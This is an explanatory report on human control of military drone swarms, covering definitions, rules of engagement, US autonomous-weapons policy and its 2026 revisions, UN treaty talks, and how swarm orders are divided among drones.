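# Human control of military drone swarms: command, rules of engagement and what happens when contact is lost

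## What a drone swarm is and what it means to control one

A military drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate to carry out a shared task. The vehicles are usually aircraft, but they can also be boats, submarines or ground robots, and one swarm can mix several types. People set the task and decide on the use of force. Software on the vehicles then divides the work. For example, one drone searches the north side of a valley while another searches the south, and if one crashes, a nearby drone takes over its area.

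Much of the military interest in swarms is about staffing. Unless it follows a pre-programmed path, even a very small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. A force that could put many drones under one person could operate far more of them with the same troops. But someone directing thirty drones at once cannot manually fly any of them, so control has to take another form.

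### Swarms and large numbers of drones

*Swarm Robotics*, a study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses a working definition of a swarm based on robots coordinating their actions towards a common goal. A hundred drones sent at one target by a hundred pilots are not a swarm, even if they look like one from the ground, because the pilots do all the coordinating. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper for a European network of disarmament institutes, Verbruggen (2019) suggested the name "proto-swarm" for attacks in which several systems strike together with no coordination inside the group. Drone light shows are not swarms either. *Swarm Robotics* gives the example of the 1,218 drones Intel flew at the 2018 Winter Olympics, all commanded by an external computer. It also reports that experts disagree about the minimum size of a swarm,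 with some accepting two drones and others wanting at least forty.

Many systems in use today fall between individually piloted drones and a swarm. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system that one assault battalion uses to carry supplies to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes for the whole group and keeps the drones from colliding. The operator can switch between drones with a click and takes manual control only in the last minutes. The description doesn't mention the drones dividing the task among themselves. Other cargo flights are even less like a swarm. When heavy drones recently carried aid to the occupied town of Oleshky, each had its own pilot, and a columnist for the Ukrainian news site LB.ua concluded that this was probably not a swarm.

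RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence institute, proposes "single operator, multi-platform" as the better description of current technology. The word "swarm" persists partly because it has no agreed definition. JAPCC's *Defining the Swarm*, from a NATO-affiliated air power centre, describes an attempt to define it that soon ran into difficulty because different military communities understood the term differently. Observers also can't see the software, so a coordinated group and a crowd of separate drones may look identical. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pointed out, for example, that news outlets called a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy a swarm when it involved many remotely controlled drones.

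Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could*, accused defence contractors of making the word "swarm" meaningless by marketing any group of their products as one. Under their own very strict definition, a swarm must adapt as a unit, with no central controller or designated leader, and in August 2025 they had seen no evidence of one anywhere. Bates runs a start-up that licenses the kind of software they recommend, so this strictness should be treated with some care. The broader definition is also more useful for questions of human control. A group that follows a leader drone raises the same difficulty as a leaderless one, because in both cases a person directs the group and software works out what each drone does.

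### Command, control and the rules on force

Command and control is the authority and the means by which a commander directs forces, learns what they are doing and changes their orders. For example, a brigade commander orders a company to hold a bridge, hears by radio that the enemy is crossing upstream, and moves the company there. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli associate command with deciding what to do, and control with getting it done by passing on the orders, watching the result and reporting back. Command and control needs communication in both directions, because if the radio fails, the commander may not learn of the crossing or be able to redirect the company.

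For a planned US air strike, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the joint force commander approves the day's missions and the air commander passes the authority to engage to the operators who carry them out. The operators remain bound by the rules and special instructions that come with the order. With a crewed aircraft, this chain of authority ends at the pilot. A swarm adds a link, because the operator gives a task to software, which directs the individual drones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli even suggest that a launched swarm exercises tactical control over its own elements, meaning the detailed local direction of movement that would otherwise fall to a junior officer.

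Engineers often use "control" for the algorithms that hold a formation or divide up tasks, and a swarm can be under excellent control in that sense while doing something its commander never wanted. Verbruggen uses "human control" for the extent of human influence on the outcome of the mission, which is the sense that matters for the use of force. This sense also covers people other than the operator. Hours before an attack, an analyst who puts forward one target and leaves out another has already narrowed what the commander will see.

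Rules of engagement are orders from a higher authority that set out when, where, against whom and how a unit may use force. They might allow a patrol guarding a bridge to fire on hostile military vehicles that approach it, but forbid the patrol to fire into the town on the far bank. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* reproduces the official US definition, which describes them as directives on the "circumstances and limitations" under which forces start or continue combat.

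The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) explains that rules of engagement both authorise and limit force, but do not assign missions or give tactical instructions. Missions come through operations orders. "Search this valley for rocket launchers" is a mission, "attack nothing within 500 metres of the village" is a rule of engagement, and a swarm's software would need both. The rules must stay within the law, and governments often make them stricter, for instance by accepting less harm to civilians than the law would permit. Governments also tend to keep their rules secret. The US standing rules are secret, and almost everyone who reviewed the Sanremo drafts thought that real-world rules had to be, so outsiders can seldom check what a fielded swarm is allowed to do.

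### The steps of an attack

Air Force doctrine divides an attack on a target that emerges during operations into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. When discussing control, it helps to use plainer names and to split the "target" step into selection and approval, because software can select a target and leave the approval to a person.

| Step | What happens | What software can do | What a person can keep |
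|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors pick up a possible target | Search an area and flag objects | Choosing the area and what to look for |
| Identify | Someone or something establishes what the object is | Compare its shape or signals with known types | Judging whether it is hostile |
| Track | The force keeps its position up to date | Follow it and pass it from drone to drone | Calling off the pursuit |
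| Select | One target comes out of several candidates | Rank the candidates and propose a drone for each | Choosing among the proposals or rejecting them |
| Approve | The attack gets or fails to get permission | Present the evidence and hold fire meanwhile | Giving or refusing permission |
| Strike | A drone attacks | Assign the drone and fly the final approach | Aborting, if there is time |
| Assess | The force learns what the attack did | Send images and estimate damage | Deciding whether to strike again |

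Some of these steps suit a machine much better than others. Under the doctrine, identification has up to three levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of vehicle or platform it is and, where possible, what its intent is. A camera with recognition software may identify the type well, but intent is much harder to judge from an image. Validating a target also means checking that an attack still serves the commander's objectives and won't disrupt other friendly operations, and a drone's sensors cannot supply most of that information.

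The decentralised swarm that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe falls in the middle of the table. A person chooses the target and authorises the swarm as a whole, and the software picks which drone to use, based on factors such as distance and payload. The Ukrainian-US company Swarmer's systems work in roughly this way. According to The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, they send several drones to an area. Then either pilots take over for the attack, or operators select targets and the drones strike them without further piloting. Swarmer's US chief executive, Alex Fink, said that the technology could not yet decide what counts as a valid target.

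Three common labels describe where the person stands in this sequence:

- With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves the target.
- With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy ties its legal categories of weapon to the same distinctions. The labels are useful, but they cover only the decision to attack. A drone that navigates entirely by itself may still need a person's approval to fire. The labels also don't show how well the decision is made. Verbruggen warns that operators who formally decide to strike may have lost track of the situation, or may accept the machine's recommendation without much thought.

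The two arrangements also work very differently when the radio link goes down. A system that needs human approval should not attack if no approval can arrive. But if a system attacks unless a human vetoes it, jamming can block the veto, and the human on the loop then can't stop the attack.

### Why a swarm is harder to control than a single weapon

A force can give each drone its own pilot as long as it has enough pilots, but one person soon becomes unable to control all the drones directly as their number grows. If each drone is always searching, tracking or returning, ten drones can be in 59,049 different combinations of states, and twenty in about 3.5 billion. Nobody needs to follow every combination, but these figures give some idea of why operators lose track of what the swarm is doing as it grows. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider direct control of the individual robots in a swarm both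 impossible and counterproductive, since it would remove the coordination that makes a swarm useful.

They give two reasons why swarms complicate the older debate about autonomous weapons. First, that debate mostly imagined one operator with one weapon or a few, for which traditional forms of control remain possible. Second, the drones in a swarm interact with each other as well as with the operator, and engineers have no general method for predicting what the group will do from the rules in each drone.

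Emergent behaviour arises from many individual rules without being written into any of them. Groups of Russia's V2U attack drones can show it on a small scale. According to The Straits Times, each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, and the colour fixes its place in the queue for targets. If the second drone detects that the first has missed, it takes over the first drone's target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue and take its followers with it. This mistake results from following a sensible rule when the view ahead is blocked.

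Verbruggen explains that only the individual drones physically exist, so many of an operator's tools work indirectly, by changing how the drones react to each other or to their surroundings, which changes how the group behaves. Orders may arrive late, and an order that would have helped a few seconds earlier can scatter the group. Even if tests show that each drone works correctly, the swarm may not. Some researchers doubt that an operator could reliably call off a swarm that had begun to act dangerously.

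Human control is still possible, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli explicitly reject the idea that swarming must eliminate it. How well humans can control a swarm depends heavily on its design. A swarm that runs one of a few pre-programmed behaviours is easier to predict than one whose members simply react to their neighbours. Verbruggen notes that decentralised swarms withstand disrupted communications best but are less predictable than centralised ones. The designs that armies most want for a jammed battlefield are therefore among the hardest to control.

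Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote that swarms were not yet operational, and Verbruggen put operational military swarms a few decades away. Small swarms are now used in combat. According to Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones*, Israel was the first state to use one, in May 2021. Swarmer's early technology has been in action since April 2024, although Ukrainian officials still describe their swarm projects as limited in scale.

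The operator of a swarm gives orders to the group rather than to each drone. Before launch, commanders and engineers set limits on where the swarm may go, how long it may fly and what it may attack. They also choose fallback rules, such as turning for home, for when contact fails or something breaks. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each one. No such plans existed because the drones worked out their paths in the air. The planners had to learn to ask instead for a box, a volume of airspace within which the swarm could fly freely.

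A box drawn on a map is a real form of control that a commander can quickly understand, but it moves the decision to a time when people know less. The officer who draws it in the morning does not know that refugees will cross it at noon, and if jamming has cut the link by then, nobody can change it.

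## What policy and doctrine require of the human controller

An officer who marks out an area for a swarm acts under authority and rules set by others. For US forces, the main rules on autonomous weapons are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive is department policy, not law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It replaced a 2012 version. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, judged that the new version revised the policy but did not radically change it.

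The directive applies only to weapons. It doesn't cover unarmed scout swarms, even if their images lead directly to an attack, or planning software that isn't part of a weapon.

### Three categories of weapon

The directive classifies a weapon mainly by who selects its targets.

| Category | Definition in brief | How it might look in a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Once activated, it is intended to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | The operator marks three rocket launchers, and the software decides which drone attacks which |
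| Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator | The operator sends the swarm into a valley to attack any launcher it finds |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | An autonomous weapon system whose operator can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable | The same swarm searches the valley while an operator watches and can call off attacks |

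Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. If the software chooses the target, the weapon is autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, even if an operator can stop the attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), a commentary in a US law and policy journal, roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop.

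A semi-autonomous weapon only loosely matches the idea of a human "in the loop". Under the U.S. Department of Defense definition, it may search for targets, track and identify them, rank the ones an operator has selected and choose when to fire. The category includes missiles that lock on to a target after launch, provided crews follow procedures that make it likely that nothing else is in the seeker's view. The operator may also select a group of targets rather than one, within limits that a later section explains. A semi-autonomous swarm could therefore strike some time after anyone last looked at the target.

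A weapon's category also depends on how the military intends to use it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in practice. A change in procedure could move the drones into another category with no change to the hardware.

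This makes it hard for outsiders to classify a weapon after an attack. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones being used against retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's strike missions.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

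The directive's central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the omission was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how the weapon operates. Relevant factors include what the weapon does, how much time there is to act and how it might fail.

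For example, a ship's captain might face thirty incoming drones on an empty sea. Deciding to switch on a defensive swarm could be all the judgment the situation allows. If the same swarm were searching a town for enemy vehicles, appropriate judgment might mean having a person examine every target. The directive leaves it to the officials who review the weapon and the commanders who use it to decide how much judgment is appropriate.

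The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. It defines weapons that attack without further input from an operator and sets out how senior officials can approve them. People in the US military have often believed that a human is required. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who said in 2021 that policy demanded a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. CSIS said the colonel was wrong. Both were referring to the 2012 version of the directive, but the confusion has continued. In 2026 a defence official told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop.

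The official may still have described current practice correctly. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no official statement ruling this out. However, a practice gives weaker assurance than a rule because commanders can change it without anyone amending the directive.

Many campaigners prefer "meaningful human control" to "judgment". Control suggests that a person can still affect what happens after the swarm launches, whereas judgment can end at launch. Yet Just Security points out that "meaningful human control" is equally ambiguous. The case for a flexible standard is fairly strong when a ship has seconds to defend itself, but without a stated minimum it is hard to show that a particular design has failed to meet the standard.

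Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It explicitly does not mean getting the risk as low as possible by never attacking.

### The duties of commanders and operators

The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. In a swarm attack, that could include the general who approved the mission, the officer who runs it and the operator at the screen. The directive does not set out how to divide the blame among them if the swarm hits the wrong building. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed legal responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, not on the software.

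Because operators need suitable equipment to take care, the U.S. Department of Defense directive requires controls that a trained operator can readily understand. The display should show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform itself. It also has to show the system's status, and operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment, and must periodically check that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions.

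Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, must also use a weapon in line with its testing, its operators' training and its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. If a swarm is approved only as a semi-autonomous weapon and enemy jamming starts to block the operator's target selections, the commander can't let the drones choose targets themselves, even if the software could do it. That would normally need a new approval from Washington.

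### Two reviews and a waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some autonomous ones, mostly for defence, which a later section covers.

The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering conduct the first review with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. They look mainly at the design and the plans, checking that the weapon will allow appropriate human judgment, that its target selection accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that it will stay within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator if it cannot. They also require a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

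Before the weapon is fielded, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. The three officials now need evidence from demonstrations and tests. This evidence must show that the weapon's controls, doctrine and training let people exercise judgment and follow the rules of engagement. It must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The officials also check for a completed legal review and a monitoring scheme that can detect changes in the surroundings, the data or the way units use the weapon.

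An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A swarm's developers might update its software often, for instance to recognise a new vehicle or cope with a new form of jamming, so how often the swarm needs new reviews depends on what counts as a substantial change. The armed services can ask a working group for advice on whether a particular weapon needs review.

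In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The clause sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the Pentagon to announce one. A waiver covers only those reviews, so the judgment standard, the duty of care and a separate requirement for a legal review still apply.

There is little public evidence on how closely weapons projects follow the Pentagon's AI policies. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone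 would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, the three "don't know" answers are not reassuring, because the directive requires monitoring for weapons that go through senior review.

### How US policy changed in 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become "AI-first". The Pentagon also pressed AI companies to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their products. No treaty or US statute specifically bans autonomous weapons, so a company that accepted those terms would have had little basis for keeping its models out of such weapons.

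Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, refused because it wanted to keep its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal court issued an injunction against the designation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, describes Anthropic's position that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The government objected to a supplier setting limits on military operations. Anthropic's condition was stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons after review, so the dispute was partly about who should decide how much human control is enough.

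It also drew attention to AI that influences an attack before any weapon launches. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign in Iran. Early in that war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled as a military facility. NDTV reports that an estimated 120 children were killed. Public accounts do not establish whether AI contributed to the mistake. But the case shows why human approval is a limited safeguard, since an officer can conscientiously approve a strike based on a wrong label.

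In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not release, a revised doctrine manual on joint targeting, the process by which US forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed a copy. The manual describes current practice as "human in the loop", with people initiating actions, and foresees a move to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. Asked about the manual, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI did not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement is consistent with the manual if the department has not yet moved to the AI-initiated systems it describes.

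On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews after that. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It also tells agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. Given its timing, that clause looks like a response to the Anthropic dispute.

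The 90 days ended in early September. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of an updated directive, so the 2023 version was still the latest available. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without publishing it, as it did with the targeting manual.

### Congress and the planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence policy bill that would write the existing review process into law, making it harder to change than a directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds some specific requirements. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The system would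 have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The draft is more precise about equipment than about human judgment. NOTUS reports that the draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, but doesn't spell out what that judgment would involve. A swarm could have a good stop button, but its operator might never have enough time or information to use it. The requirement for intervention could also be hard to meet when jamming cuts the link, unless regulators accept behaviour set before launch as a substitute.

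Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by putting into law the central role of humans in decisions to use force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, was more concerned that new technology could make a policy outdated within six months, and said that US policy had to take account of what adversaries were doing.

The Senate's rules for autonomous weapons are still a proposal, as no final defence act had appeared by early December. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The two chambers were still working on a common text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections,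 and the bill's future was uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran, according to the law firm analysis in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials aim to choose a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. Congress would have to pass a law to create a full command of this type, but according to the memo, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if it does not. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in early December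 that support in the defence bill was doubtful.

The command's approved mission statement is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and does not mention human judgment. The command must still follow the directive, but the omission could affect how operators learn to apply it. The Senate committee's draft proposes a similar command with responsibility for joint training and doctrine. If Congress agrees, that command's staff might decide in practice how many drones an operator supervises and when the operator has to look at a target.

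### Positions of other governments

The UK and NATO have also left room for weapons that attack without a person approving each target. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence opposed systems that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle, but argued that real-time supervision could be an unnecessary restriction, for example when a ship is defending itself against hypersonic missiles. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for appropriate interaction between humans and machines, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

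China has supported banning a narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper for UN talks, it defined unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and evolve by themselves beyond human expectations. A swarm that an operator could halt would lack at least one of these features. The paper treated highly autonomous weapons as acceptable if they stayed under human control and people could suspend them at any time.

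Russia agreed in a 2021 paper for the same talks that humans should control such weapons, but wanted each state to choose its own form of control. That could permit weapons like Russia's V2U attack drone, which, according to Just Security, can reportedly select and attack targets without any operator involvement. Much of the public information about the drone comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in how people see Russian weapons.

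These papers are four to five years old, and the governments may have changed their views since. Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, gives some evidence of Ukrainian practice. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then continue if they lost the signal, identify and prioritise targets with their cameras, and detonate on impact. That is close to what the US calls a semi-autonomous weapon. Israel's position is clearest on a treaty, where it has sided with the United States and Russia against binding rules.

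The US and Chinese presidents discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". No written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. It is not publicly known whether "involved" means approving each target or only launching the swarm, and requiring a human only for the launch would change little for either military.

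### The treaty talks

The main international negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. A group of government experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on what its mandate called "elements of an instrument", a deliberately vague phrase that left open whether the result would be a treaty. In a United Nations transcript (2026), the group's chair reports that it adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September.

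According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. This goes a little further than the US directive, whose standard mentions only judgment. An earlier draft from the CCW expert group (CCW GGE, 2026) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under that draft, states were also not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war, although they could keep, acquire or transfer the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures.

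Some governments immediately limited what they had agreed to. In remarks transcribed by the United Nations, Türkiye said that the references to control and judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on weakening the text. The final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The reference to predictability would have been especially important for swarms, because their group behaviour is hard to foresee.

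The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument but did not get consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The conference gave the experts two more years, until 2028, to develop an instrument.

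According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts can also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including a binding protocol. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

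Support for a treaty is broad, though the published figures measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The largest figure, 163, is the number of states that backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution which, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called for the negotiation of an instrument. The convention works by consensus, so a majority in the General Assembly cannot force a decision under it.

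### The arguments over a binding rule

The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. In a working paper for the experts' final session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature". A tank qualifies, but a farmhouse where soldiers are sleeping does not, because it is a military target only while they use it. A drone's software might not detect that they have left.

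For swarms, these proposals would matter more than a general promise of human control. A swarm would still be allowed to find and attack tanks without a person approving each target, if its behaviour was predictable enough and it met the other restrictions. It would not be allowed to choose individual soldiers to attack. Designs that produce unpredictable group behaviour might be illegal even if every drone worked correctly.

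Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also warns that nobody may be accountable for unlawful killings, and argues that states should act before militaries come to depend on these weapons. Brazil's ambassador similarly complained in Geneva that the technology was moving faster than the diplomacy.

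The United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient. The laws of war already forbid states and people from attacking civilians or attacking indiscriminately, whatever weapon they use. On this view, a commander who launches a swarm that can't tell soldiers from civilians where it will fight is already breaking the law. US officials also maintain that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. In a 2018 paper for the experts, the United States argued that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians, for instance by making weapons more accurate. In its policy, the White House also accuses US rivals of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight.

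Both sides accept that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, so much of their disagreement is about what a commander can know before launch. If a commander can predict well enough what a swarm will attack, the existing duties may work. They work much less well if the swarm meets a situation nobody foresaw, because the person the law holds responsible never considered that target. A ban on attacking people would remove some of those cases without relying on the commander's foresight. But it would be hard to verify, because an inspector could examine a captured drone and still not know which mode its operators had used.

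## How orders reach a swarm and are divided among the drones

Suppose an operator has ten scout drones and an order to search a valley for rocket launchers. The operator draws the valley on a map and presses "search", and a few seconds later ten drones are flying ten different routes that nobody chose one by one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli divide what happens in between into three layers:

- Command is what people order, here a search of the valley.
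- Control is how the order becomes tasks for particular drones, for instance through one drone that cuts the valley into ten strips.
- Coordination is how the drones carry out those tasks together, for instance by closing the gap if one of them crashes.

"Control" here has the narrower engineering sense described earlier. During a mission, the operator works mostly in the command layer. People shape the other two layers mainly by writing the software, often long before anyone knows which valley the drones will search.

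### What an operator can order

The commands that worked in tests by 2020 were mostly for movement, such as flying in formation, searching an area or patrolling a perimeter. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give a slightly longer example: go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around any you find. Programmers have to define "red thing" and "protective boundary" beforehand. If they define the boundary as a circle 50 metres across, the swarm will form that circle even where it gives no protection.

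Some projects aim to let operators give broader orders. In a firefighting scenario, a person tells the swarm to secure a perimeter, and the software works out what that involves. This saves the operator a lot of work, but it also means the software determines when the perimeter is secure.

Operators can also choose from a playbook, a library of tactics that engineers have programmed in advance. Verbruggen expected this to be the most common method on the battlefield. The method is fairly predictable, but the tactics reflect what their designers intended, and the designers may not have foreseen the operator's situation. Verbruggen compares this with two US air defence systems, Aegis and Patriot. Commanders of Aegis ships write a doctrine for each mission that limits how the system may act, whereas Patriot crews choose among pre-programmed modes and have much less room to adapt them.

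A playbook doesn't guarantee the right result either. The US military's Golden Horde programme developed bombs that communicated to divide targets among themselves. Beyond the Horizon's *Drone swarms* describes a December 2020 test in which two weapons used a programmed playbook and the wrong target was bombed. The programme also rehearsed tactics in a simulator called Colosseum, where every weapon had a "digital twin", according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*.

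The indirect methods include changing the minimum distance between drones and placing virtual "pheromones" on a digital map to attract drones to a feature such as a ridge or keep them away from it. Verbruggen considers these methods less suitable for novices because they require a close understanding of how the swarm will respond. Engineers mostly fix settings such as spacing during development because the effects of changing them are hard to predict.

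In CODE, a project run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the drones' software recommended actions, and a human supervisor could approve them, reject them or tell the group to collect more data. CODE's manager did not consider it a swarm, but the method is also useful for swarms because it lets the operator see part of the plan before the drones act on it.

### Four ways to divide the work

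Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, described four arrangements, from the most to the least centralised. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use a slightly different list, partly because they separate which drones receive an order from how the drones settle the details. A real swarm can mix these methods, for example with squad leaders that hold auctions within their squads.

**One central controller.** The operator's order goes to a single machine, often one of the drones, which gives each of the others a task. In the valley example, it would assign ten strips to ten drones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control, where a control centre coordinates the aircraft and pilots fly them. The Ukrainian cargo system described earlier also plans centrally, using software that calculates routes for the whole group. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the system doubled one battalion's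 deliveries within a month.

The obvious weakness is the loss of the controller. Designers can set a rule for choosing a successor, such as the drone with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest, but only drones with the right equipment can take over. If the controller's radio fails for only part of the swarm, some drones might follow a new controller while the others still follow the old one.

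**Squad leaders.** The operator's order goes to several leaders, each of which directs a few drones. Two leaders might each take half the valley and split it into five strips. Losing one leader affects only that squad. However, orders pass through more steps, and the delay grows with the size of the group. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that this arrangement works particularly well for small groups.

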